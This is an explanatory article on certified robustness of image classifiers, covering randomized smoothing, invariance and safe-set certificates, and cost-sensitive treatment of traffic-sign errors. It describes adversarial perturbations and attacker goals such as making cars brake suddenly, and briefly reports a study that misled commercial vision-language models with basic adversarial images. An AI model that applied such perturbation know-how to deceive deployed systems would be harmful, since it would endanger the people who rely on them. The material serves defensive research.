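# Safe-Set Certificates: Guaranteeing That an Attacked Classifier Stays Within Acceptable Labels

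## What a robustness certificate normally proves

A safe-set certificate is a mathematical proof that an attacker who slightly alters a classifier's input cannot push the output outside a set of acceptable labels. It loosens an older guarantee that the label will not change at all. The two guarantees share most of their mathematics, which researchers first worked out for the stricter one.

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. In a car that reads speed-limit signs, the input is a photograph and the labels might be 30, 50, 80 and 100. The program handles the photograph as a row of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images from ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are usually 224 by 224 pixels when given to a classifier, which makes 150,528 numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an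 attacker makes to those numbers to alter the classifier's output, and people looking at the picture often don't notice it.

The literature mostly uses two measures of a "small" change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance: square the change to each number, add up the squares, and take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the scale of an ℓ2 budget. On images whose brightness levels run from 0 to 255, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread over all 150,528 numbers in the image, the same budget changes each by about two thirds of a level. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels allows a much larger total change, since the attacker may change every number by 8 levels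 at once, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12. A guarantee in one norm therefore implies a guarantee in the other, but a much weaker one. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates to this conversion.

The weakness is more than a decade old, and exploiting it is still practical. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial models that interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using only basic attack techniques that had been public for years.

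The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network to withstand them. They can then test the network against every attack they know, but those tests can't show that it will withstand a new one. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, with single papers refuting eight, nine, ten or thirteen at a time. *Position* (2025) traces one such chain: adversarial training stopped attacks that compute the perturbation in a single step, attackers moved to several steps, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then targeted distillation. A proof that covers every perturbation up to a given size also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. It may still not make a deployed system secure,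 because an attacker can use larger perturbations.

### The invariance certificate

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state the usual definition as a yes-or-no test. Take a classifier f, an input x and a perturbation size r. The test may answer yes only if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

A guarantee of this form is an invariance certificate. The largest r for which it holds at x is the certified radius at x. If the method answers "no", it may have failed to find a proof even though no attack exists.

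In practice, the defender has only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still applies because distance is the same in both directions. If it holds with radius r at the received image, and the clean original lies within r of that image, the classifier gives both the same label.

A robustness certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate can be valid even where the model is confidently wrong. If the car reads a 50 sign as 100, the certificate proves only that no small perturbation will change that reading.

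Methods for producing such proofs fall into two families. Deterministic methods compute limits on the network's output scores. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that it won first place. Other deterministic methods build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate, its Lipschitz constant, and calculate the radius from the gap between the two highest scores. The resulting guarantees carry no statistical error, but they are hard to obtain for large networks. Exact verification of networks built from the common ReLU units is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case when the network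 is large.

The second family, randomized smoothing, runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and the certificate applies to the result of that vote. The method does not analyse the network itself, so it works for any network the defender can run, whatever its size or design. But the guarantee has a small probability of error, because a computer can draw only finitely many noisy copies.

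### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Start with an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. To every number in the image x, add an independent random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The parameter σ is the width of the noise, and it stays the same for all inputs. Run f on the noisy copy, record the label, and repeat with fresh noise. The share of noisy copies that f assigns to a class c is the class probability of c at x:

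p_c(x) = P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest class probability. This is a plurality vote, so the winning label needs more votes than any other label but not a majority.

Suppose the photograph shows a 50 km/h sign, σ is 0.5, and the class probabilities are 0.60 for 50, 0.30 for 30, 0.08 for 80 and 0.02 for 100. The smoothed classifier returns 50.

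The vote resists attack because the noisy copies of x overlap with those of a nearby x′. The base classifier receives many of the same images in both cases, so its votes cannot differ too much. The overlap depends on the perturbation's size relative to σ. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 is two standard deviations of the noise. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random noise as drowning out the small deliberate change. A typical noise vector on an ImageNet picture at this σ has an ℓ2 length of about 194, but comparing that with the perturbation's length of 1 makes the method look stronger than it is.

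This only helps if the base classifier can classify noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified performance drops sharply when the base classifier has been trained only on clean images. Developers therefore normally train it on noisy images, which somewhat reduces its accuracy on clean ones.

### How far a class probability can move

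One inequality carries most of the theory. If a class has probability p at x, then at any point at ℓ2 distance r from x its probability lies between

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The calculation converts the probability into a position on the axis of the bell curve, moves that position down by r/σ for the lower bound or up by r/σ for the upper bound, and converts back. For the sign, a perturbation of size 0.1 gives r/σ = 0.2, so the probability of the label 50 can fall from 0.60 to 0.52 at worst, and the probability of the label 30 can rise from 0.30 to 0.37 at most.

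This shift bound comes from considering the region of image space that the base classifier labels 50. The class probability at x is the share of the noise cloud around x that falls in this region. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud by a distance r. We know only that the region contained a share p of the original cloud, so a safe bound has to allow for the region shape that would lose the largest share of the cloud after the move.

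The density ratio at a point is the density of the moved cloud there divided by the density of the original cloud. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far along the attacker's direction the point lies, and it is lower for points further back. The worst region therefore consists of the points furthest back, with just enough of them to make up its share p. This region is a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to the attacker's step. Any bump in the boundary would replace points with a low ratio by points with a higher one, which would reduce the loss. The largest possible gain comes from the mirror image, a half-space that lies ahead.

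The formula then follows from the distance between the cloud's centre and the half-space's boundary. If a half-space holds a share p of the original cloud, its boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x (behind x if p is below one half). After the centre moves forward by r, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and dividing by σ gives the lower bound. Cohen and colleagues prove both directions with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests. Two other papers from 2019 state the same fact more compactly. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* proves for σ = 1 that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, never changes by more than the image does. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* gives the limit for general σ, which is 1/σ times the change in the image.

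The proof requires no assumptions about the base classifier. It also works for any yes-or-no question about the base classifier's output, so p can instead be the probability that the output falls in some group of labels.

### The invariance radius

Call the top class A and the runner-up B, with class probabilities p_A and p_B. Under attack, the first falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) at worst and the second rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ) at most. A stays ahead as long as the first number exceeds the second, which holds for every r below

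R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

This is the invariance radius of Cohen and colleagues. Every other class starts no higher than B, so the same R covers them all. For the sign, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.524, so R is 0.25 × 0.777, or about 0.19. At that distance both bounds are equal at 0.446, and beyond it the label 30 might win. R does not depend on the probabilities of 80 and 100.

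R is the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same p_A and p_B at x, but for which A no longer wins the vote at the perturbed input. This classifier assigns A to a half-space behind x and B to a half-space ahead of it, along the direction of the perturbation. Real networks have more complicated decision regions, so the smoothed classifier may well withstand perturbations larger than R, but proving this would require knowing more about the network.

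Many papers report a simpler and smaller radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which comes from replacing p_B with its upper bound, 1 − p_A. For the sign, this gives 0.13 instead of 0.19, because it treats the 40 per cent of votes that did not go to the label 50 as votes for a single rival. The simpler formula certifies nothing when the top class has half of the votes or fewer.

### Certified accuracy and the cost of sampling

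A radius describes one input. To compare whole classifiers, researchers use certified accuracy at radius r: the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least r. Cohen and colleagues obtained these figures on a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
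| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

Increasing σ enlarges every radius in the formula, but the extra noise also obscures the image, which is why the figures in the last row fall.

Deterministic methods still trail smoothing on this benchmark. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound to two billion parameters and certified 22.4 per cent at radius 1, a record for that type of network. At radius 0.14 it certified 41.2 per cent, compared with the 56.1 per cent that Zargarbashi and colleagues report for smoothing. The comparison is not exact, because the Lipschitz figures hold with certainty while the smoothing figure allows a 5 per cent chance of error.

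The Lipschitz network also needs only one run per image. Smoothing has to estimate its class probabilities by sampling, and *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the computation this takes. The standard procedure runs the base classifier up to 100,000 times per image. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Newer hardware reduces the time but not the number of runs. Prediction without a certificate takes only 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds per image.

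Much of the computation goes into certifying large radii, because a finite sample cannot prove that a class probability equals 1, even if the base classifier gives the same answer every time. At the customary error rate of 0.1 per cent, 2,000 unanimous votes support a radius of at most 2.7σ, and 100,000 raise this only to 3.8σ. Many inputs need fewer votes. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten samples can be enough to show that an input cannot be certified, and gives a procedure that stops sampling as soon as the evidence shows whether a chosen radius can be certified.

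Park and colleagues go further by training a second network to predict the vote's outcome from the clean image. One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version's on four smaller image collections. After roughly 50,000 to 100,000 queries, the computation saved exceeds the computation spent on preparation. But the main comparison allows both methods a 25 per cent error rate, far above the usual 0.1 per cent. The guarantee also depends on incoming images resembling those used to calibrate the second network, and an image that an attacker has already altered may not.

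## Why all misclassifications should not count alike

An invariance certificate counts every change of label as a failure. For the 50 sign, the competing label that limits the certified radius is 30, which would only make the car drive more slowly, not 80 or 100, which would make it speed.

The argument against this equal treatment has four steps, each less simple than it sounds. Some misclassifications do far more harm than others. Attackers want particular ones. An invariance certificate fails as soon as any other label comes close, however harmless that label is. So it signals danger where there is little or none, and developers who train for it work on distinctions that don't matter.

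### Errors differ in harm

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, point out that labelling a malicious program as benign does more damage than the reverse, and that labelling a rare cancerous lesion as benign is extremely harmful. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, describe a model that mistakes a leopard for a jaguar, an error they call understandable even if an attacker caused it. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts mistaking a traffic sign for a pedestrian with mistaking a bus for a pickup truck. It also says that all earlier work counted such errors equally, which overlooks Zhang and Evans. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, proposed measuring both the number and severity of an attacked classifier's mistakes.

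The idea comes from cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning that took shape around 2000, mostly without attackers in mind. In 1999 Pedro Domingos published a procedure that wraps around any classifier and makes it take account of unequal costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the underlying rule. A cost matrix gives the cost C(i, j) of predicting class i when the true class is j. The classifier should predict the class i with the lowest expected cost,

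Σ_j P(j | x) C(i, j).

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, give a medical example in which telling a cancer patient that they are healthy carries a penalty of 100, and telling a healthy patient that they have cancer carries a penalty of 1. To minimise the expected penalty, a classifier should diagnose cancer whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The best label is therefore often not the most probable one.

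An attacker undermines this rule in two ways. The rule multiplies each cost by a probability, so an error that almost never happens gets almost no weight. But an attacker can make that error happen every time, so the test should be whether any permitted perturbation can produce it. The rule also relies on the classifier's probability estimates, which a perturbation distorts. Zhang and Evans tested ordinary cost-sensitive classifiers and found them ineffective against adversaries. A few earlier researchers had combined costs with attackers, for instance in spam filtering, but only for simple classifiers and without any guarantee.

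Misclassification costs are hard to specify correctly. Elkan examines a cost matrix published with a German credit dataset. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. A bank with one customer in each of the matrix's four categories gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4, while a bank with four good borrowers gains 4. The difference is 8, but the matrix gives 6. If a published matrix with four entries can be inconsistent, one covering the 1,806 possible errors among 43 traffic signs is unlikely to be entirely correct.

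Sometimes nobody knows how harmful each kind of error is. For such cases, Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, examined the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error instead of assigning each a fixed weight.

A safe set requires less detail than a cost matrix because developers only have to decide which labels are acceptable, not whether one error is five times as bad as another. Developers who don't make that decision are still using a cost matrix, one that treats every error as equally bad, which is a poor judgement for lesions and malware. People may still disagree about which labels are acceptable, and they can't settle that mathematically.

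### Attackers want particular errors

Misclassifications also should not count alike because attackers may prefer some to others. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who wants cars to slow down suddenly so that the vehicles behind run into them. The attack succeeds if the classifier reads a speed-limit sign as a stop, no-entry or no-vehicles sign, or as a limit no more than half the real one, but no other error will do. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about banknotes, where an attacker gains most from the large denominations. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2023) notes that in fraud detection, too, an adversary may value some successful attacks more than others.

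Lin and colleagues checked whether the usual measures of robustness capture such aims. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. For each of twelve combinations of network design and perturbation limit, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared each network's resistance to the slow-down attack with its ordinary accuracy, its resistance to any error, and its resistance to a wrong label picked at random. All the correlations lay between −0.4 and 0.4, which they class as weak or negligible. So a developer who chose the network with the best conventional score would have learned little about its resistance to this attack. The correlations might well be higher among networks that differ more than these did.

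The same experiments also support the objection that attackers can change their aim, and that a defence built around one aim may be weak against another. On ImageNet and a collection of faces, the same network's score varied widely with the group of labels the attacker started from and the group the attacker aimed for.

A safe set avoids most of this problem if it is based on what the defender can tolerate rather than on a guess about what the attacker wants. Every label outside the set then counts as unsafe, including those no attacker has yet thought of using. Zhang and Evans likewise define cost as harm to whoever deploys the model. A safe-set certificate requires more than what *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls targeted robustness, which protects only against specific target labels. The certificate still applies if the attacker changes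 goals, unless the new goal is inside the safe set.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) raises a more basic doubt by pointing out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which is easier than computing a perturbation. That is a fair point about roads, but it counts against every kind of robustness certificate. The paper concludes that small perturbations are mostly a matter of reliability, not security. On that view, the case for weighing errors by harm has to rest only on their consequences, not on which errors attackers prefer.

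### The nearest wrong label is often a harmless one

In many image collections, classifiers most easily confuse things that are similar. Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity*, trained a small network for certified robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It labelled dogs as cats 33.5 per cent of the time, but as cars only 7.5 per cent. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that attacks on robustly trained networks succeed less often when they must move a picture between broad groups of classes. Similarly, a network that Zhang and Evans trained for overall robustness on handwritten digits left about 10 per cent of 4s without a guarantee against being read as 9, compared with 0.26 per cent of 1s.

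Leino and Fredrikson tested certificates on satellite pictures. Pictures of highways often also contain fields, houses or a river, each of which has its own label. A network that had to guarantee a single label left 39 per cent of the highway pictures unclassified. A second network, which could guarantee a group of up to three labels, certified 72 per cent of those unclassified pictures, often with sensible groups such as "highway" and "annual crop".

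That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the relaxation, because the second network could use any group it arrived at. The gain was smaller with groups that Leino and Fredrikson had picked in advance as reasonable. Over all ten classes, the share of refused pictures fell from 20.4 per cent to 17.0 or 15.1 per cent, depending on the groups, compared with 7.3 per cent when any group was allowed.

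Confusing similar labels can still be dangerous, and Wang and colleagues claim only that it is likely to do less harm. A malignant lesion may look much like a benign one. Speed-limit signs with different numbers also look alike, and Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, report that their models often misread a 20 sign as 70. When the label most easily confused with the correct one is also the dangerous one, relaxing the guarantee gains nothing.

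A label that is harmless by itself may also cause trouble further down the system. Wang and colleagues observe that a car which reads 40 as 30 only changes its speed. But suppose an attacker alters a 50 sign so that one car reads 30 while the car behind it reads 50. Both labels are in the safe set and both certificates hold, yet the second car is closing on the first at 20 km/h. Leino and Fredrikson suggest that an attacker's power to choose among plausible labels may be inconsequential, but that depends on what the rest of the system does with the label. Whoever writes the safe set therefore has to judge each label by what the vehicle will do as a result, and should keep to invariance if a later component needs the label to stay the same.

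### Effort spent on harmless distinctions

Training for invariance pushes a network to keep every pair of classes apart by the same distance, which can make it less accurate. When Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels in each pixel value, its error rate on unattacked pictures rose from about 22 to 57 per cent. They attribute the increase to similar classes. The region of permitted changes around a dog picture, as the training method estimates it, may overlap with the region around a cat picture, and then the network can't label all of one region "dog" and all of the other "cat". Zhang and Evans conclude that earlier methods used much of a network's capacity on "unimportant transformations".

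*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that similar classes compete. Loosening the robustness requirement for dogs alone raised accuracy under attack from 26.2 to 33.6 per cent for cats and lowered it from 43.0 to 34.1 per cent for dogs. This trade-off between two similar classes doesn't show that effort saved on separating cats from dogs would help separate dogs from trucks. Training with unequal weights tests this directly, and Zhang and Evans report that it reduces the more heavily weighted errors while keeping ordinary accuracy about the same.

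Shen and colleagues accept that protecting chosen classes can reduce accuracy on the others. This trade-off is worthwhile if the developer has correctly judged how harmful each kind of error is. Otherwise, the network loses accuracy on classes where mistakes turn out to matter.

### A severity table for traffic signs

Gao and colleagues have published a full table of how serious each traffic-sign error is, so we can test these ideas on the 50 sign. They used failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail, traces the effects of each, and ranks them by probability times severity. They gave every pair of true and predicted signs one of three severity levels: 0 for no safety risk, 1 for minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident, and 2 for a possible serious accident. The probabilities came from test data, but the severity levels are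 their own judgement. So is their scoring rule, which counts one level-2 error as much as ten level-1 errors.

They drew up one table for the German signs and another for a second collection, ArTS, which has a different list of speed limits. For a 50 sign, the tables give these levels (a dash means that the collection has no such sign):

| 50 read as | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 | Stop |
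|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ArTS | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |

These ratings often count reading a speed limit too low as a severe error. For example, reading 50 as 20 is as severe as reading it as 80. Among the eight German speed limits, the table rates 19 of the 28 possible readings that are too low as severe, compared with 22 of the 28 that are too high. Direction still matters somewhat, since reading 80 as 50 is minor while reading 50 as 80 is severe. One reason for rating low readings so harshly is that a wrong label may cause abrupt braking, which Gao and colleagues list among the effects of a misread sign.

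The slow-down attacker wants to exploit this danger. For all true limits up to 80, the low readings that the German table rates as severe are exactly those that meet the attacker's condition of half the real limit or less. Two groups of researchers thus chose the same threshold, apparently independently. Under it, misreading a 50 sign as 20 is severe, but misreading it as 30 is not.

The second table, for ArTS, rates 30 differently. It assigns level 1 to the limits next to the true one in the list and level 2 to all other limits. The ArTS list contains a 40, so 30 is two steps away from 50 and counts as severe. The German list has no 40, so 30 is next to 50. The same error on the same road therefore gets a different rating depending on which other labels the classifier can output. Treating 30 as safe for a 50 sign is defensible but not obviously right. Anyone who defines "safe" as level 1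 or below would also have to accept 60, which is over the limit.

Even a rough table can change which network looks better. Gao and colleagues attacked two standard networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, with perturbations computed in several steps. Under attack, VGG16 classified slightly more of the German signs correctly (56.8 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for EfficientNetB0), but it made 195 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 118. Severe errors were only about 4 per cent of EfficientNetB0's errors under attack. An attacker who aimed for severe errors, rather than any error, would presumably have caused more of them.

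### What equal weighting has in its favour

Some entries in the German table are hard to defend. For example, the table assigns level 0, no safety risk, to misreading a stop sign as "go right". If a developer built the safe set for stop signs from the level-0 entries, a certificate could correctly prove that no small perturbation moves the label outside that set, yet an attacker could still make the car turn right without stopping.

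An invariance certificate can't fail in this way because it requires no judgement about harm. If the predicted label is acceptable, proving that it won't change also proves that the output stays acceptable, whatever else the safe set contains. A badly written safe set gives false reassurance, which in a car is usually worse than the false alarms that invariance certificates typically produce.

This is a good reason to prefer invariance wherever a developer can get it at a useful radius. Often that isn't possible, as with the refused highway pictures, and a system that refuses two pictures in five may lead its operators to use labels with no guarantee. With randomized smoothing, the developer can calculate the invariance radius and the safe-set radius from the same class probabilities and report both. If the safe-set radius is much larger, most of the guarantee depends on somebody's judgement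 about harm, so that judgement is worth rechecking.

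## What a safe-set certificate promises

Once a developer has decided which labels are acceptable for an input, the definition is short. Take a classifier f, an input x, a perturbation size r and a safe set S. A safe-set certificate at x with radius r is a proof that

f(x′) ∈ S for every x′ within distance r of x,

where ∈ means "is a member of". The label may differ from one x′ to the next, provided that it never leaves S. Brau and colleagues describe certified robustness in general as a guarantee that no small perturbation moves the outcome "outside a tolerance". Here, S is the tolerance.

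In the running example, the photograph shows a 50 km/h sign, the classifier can answer 50, 30, 80 or 100, and S = {50, 30}. A certificate with radius 0.3 would prove that no perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3 or less makes the classifier answer 80 or 100. The attacker may still be able to make it answer 30.

The condition also has to hold at x itself. If the classifier reads the unaltered photograph as 100, which is outside S, no safe-set certificate exists at any radius, though an invariance certificate may still exist. A safe-set certificate is therefore weaker than an invariance certificate only when the predicted label is in S. Unlike an invariance certificate, it also gives some assurance that the reading is acceptable, but only if S fits what the sign really shows, which isn't known in advance when a car is on the road.

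### Reading the safe set off a cost matrix

A developer who already has a cost matrix can derive S from it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, give each true class y its own row, in which C_yk is the harm done when the classifier labels an input of class y as k. (Elkan writes the two indices in the opposite order.) The unsafe labels are those with a positive cost, which leaves

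S = { k : C_yk = 0 }.

For the 50 sign, the German severity table of Gao and colleagues has such a row: 0 for 50, 1 for 30, and 2 for both 80 and 100. Applied literally, the rule gives S = {50}, because even a minor effect has a positive cost. If the developer counts only level 2 as unsafe, the same row gives S = {50, 30}, the safe set of the running example. A row of graded costs therefore needs a cutoff to define a safe set, and the cutoff, like the entries, is a judgement about harm.

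The conversion discards the size of each cost. Whether reading 50 as 100 costs 2 or 200, the label 100 is simply outside S.

Xin and colleagues take a zero to mean that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause the corresponding error, but for a safe set it has to mean that the system can tolerate that error.

Xin and colleagues also set every radius to zero when the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong. If it mislabels the unaltered photograph as 30, their radius is zero even when 30 is in the safe set. Under the definition above, the radius can still be positive, so published figures based on their measure may understate how often the output stays acceptable.

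### Why a larger safe set never shrinks the radius

The true radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gives an unsafe label. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on that distance.

Suppose a second safe set T contains every label in S. Any label outside T is also outside S, so every input that counts as a failure under T also counts as one under S. The nearest failure under T therefore cannot be closer than the nearest failure under S, so the true radius for T is at least as large as the true radius for S. This holds for any classifier and any way of measuring distance.

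Accepting another label often leaves the radius unchanged, however, because the radius grows only if that label was the one limiting it. Suppose the nearest image that the classifier reads as 30 lies at distance 0.4 from the photograph, the nearest read as 80 at 0.9, and the nearest read as 100 at 1.5. With S = {50}, the true radius is 0.4. Accepting 30 as well raises it to 0.9. Accepting 80 instead of 30 leaves it at 0.4, because the nearest failure is still the image read as 30. Accepting both 30 and 100 gives 0.9, the same as accepting 30 alone.

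A safe-set certificate is an invariance certificate when S contains only the predicted label. If S contains every label, the radius is infinite for any classifier, even one that answers at random, so the certificate is uninformative. Between these cases, a developer can try to increase a disappointing radius by declaring one more label acceptable. A safe-set radius therefore means little unless S is published with it, and the radii of two systems are comparable only if both use the same S.

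A certified radius also depends on the proof method, so it may lack properties that the true radius has. For randomized smoothing, Xin and colleagues prove that when the predicted label is safe, their certified safe-set radius is still never smaller than the invariance radius, and that the two are equal if every other label is unsafe.

### Three conditions that keep unsafe labels from winning

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the highest-scoring label. In a smoothed classifier, the scores are the class probabilities. Proving that the label stays in S therefore means proving that certain scores stay above others, and one can try to prove any of three conditions. An input is permitted if it lies within distance r of x.

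- The fixed-class condition: one safe class scores higher than every unsafe class at every permitted input.
- The matched-class condition: for each unsafe class there is a safe class that scores higher than it at every permitted input. Different unsafe classes may have different matches.
- The pointwise condition: at each permitted input, some safe class scores higher than all the unsafe classes. Which safe class does so may vary from input to input.

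Ignoring ties, the pointwise condition is equivalent to the certificate's guarantee, because the top label is safe exactly when some safe class scores higher than every unsafe class. The other two conditions are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary.

The fixed-class condition implies the matched-class condition, since the one safe class can serve as the match for every unsafe class. The matched-class condition implies the pointwise one because, at any permitted input, the match for the highest-scoring unsafe class scores higher than that class, and so higher than every unsafe class.

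Neither implication works in reverse, as four sets of class probabilities for the 50 sign show:

| Image | 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Altered image A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Altered image B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Altered image C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 30 |

Suppose first that the attacker can produce only images A and B. On both images, 50 scores higher than 80 and 30 scores higher than 100. Each unsafe label therefore has a safe label that always outscores it, so the matched-class condition holds. The fixed-class condition fails because neither safe label outscores both unsafe ones on both images: 50 scores below 100 on image B, and 30 scores below 80 on image A.

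Now suppose that the attacker can produce only images A and C. Label 80 scores higher than safe label 30 on A and higher than safe label 50 on C, so neither safe label beats it on both images. Label 80 still never wins, because label 50 beats it on A and label 30 beats it on C. The promise therefore holds even though both sufficient conditions fail.

The difference matters because many proof methods compare classes in pairs. For each pair of a safe and an unsafe class, they compute a lower bound on the gap between the two scores over all permitted inputs. Two safe and two unsafe classes give four bounds. If both bounds for one safe class are positive, the fixed-class condition holds. If each unsafe class has at least one positive bound, the matched-class condition holds. Proving the promise for A and C requires treating the two safe scores together. Pairwise bounds cannot prove it, because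 the gap between 50 and 80 is negative on one image and the gap between 30 and 80 is negative on the other.

Smoothing certificates usually establish the fixed-class condition. Zargarbashi and colleagues' invariance test compares the top class with every other class, while Xin and colleagues compare it with the unsafe classes only. With Xin and colleagues' comparison, the label 30 may overtake 50 without affecting the proof, as long as 50 stays ahead of 80 and 100. Matching would not improve on this when the method bounds each class probability separately, because the most likely safe class has the highest guaranteed minimum and is the best match for every unsafe class.

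This kind of certificate can fail even when the output would have stayed safe. This may happen because the bounds are generally loose, or because the top-ranked label changes from one safe label to another. Additional noisy samples would not fix the second problem.

### When there are only two labels

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, such as a filter that sorts programs into "malware" and "harmless". A safe-set certificate is then an invariance certificate if S contains only the label the filter predicts, and it guarantees nothing if S contains both labels. Unequal harm can therefore affect only which inputs receive a guarantee. The developer sets S = {malware} for malware and, if false alarms are tolerable, accepts both labels for harmless programs.

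In 2023, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues treated this as a separate problem in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. They call the class that needs the guarantee the sensitive class. Their standard example is spam, where they say the attacker only ever wants a bad message to pass as a good one. That is a little too strong, since somebody might also want a rival's messages blocked. The one-sided guarantee fits cases where false alarms do little harm and nobody gains much by causing them.

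Giving up the guarantee for one class makes the proof for the other much easier. A feature-convex network passes the input through a simple function φ, chosen so that its Lipschitz constant is known. A network g then turns the result into a single score, and the classifier predicts the sensitive class if that score is positive. g is convex by design, meaning its graph never drops below any of its tangent planes. ReLU units and non-negative weights between the layers ensure this, because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function.

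Suppose that the score at x is positive. The tangent plane at that point slopes downwards in some direction, and its steepness limits how quickly it can reach zero. The true score lies on or above the plane, so it cannot reach zero any sooner. This gives the radius

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / ( Lip(φ) × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* ).

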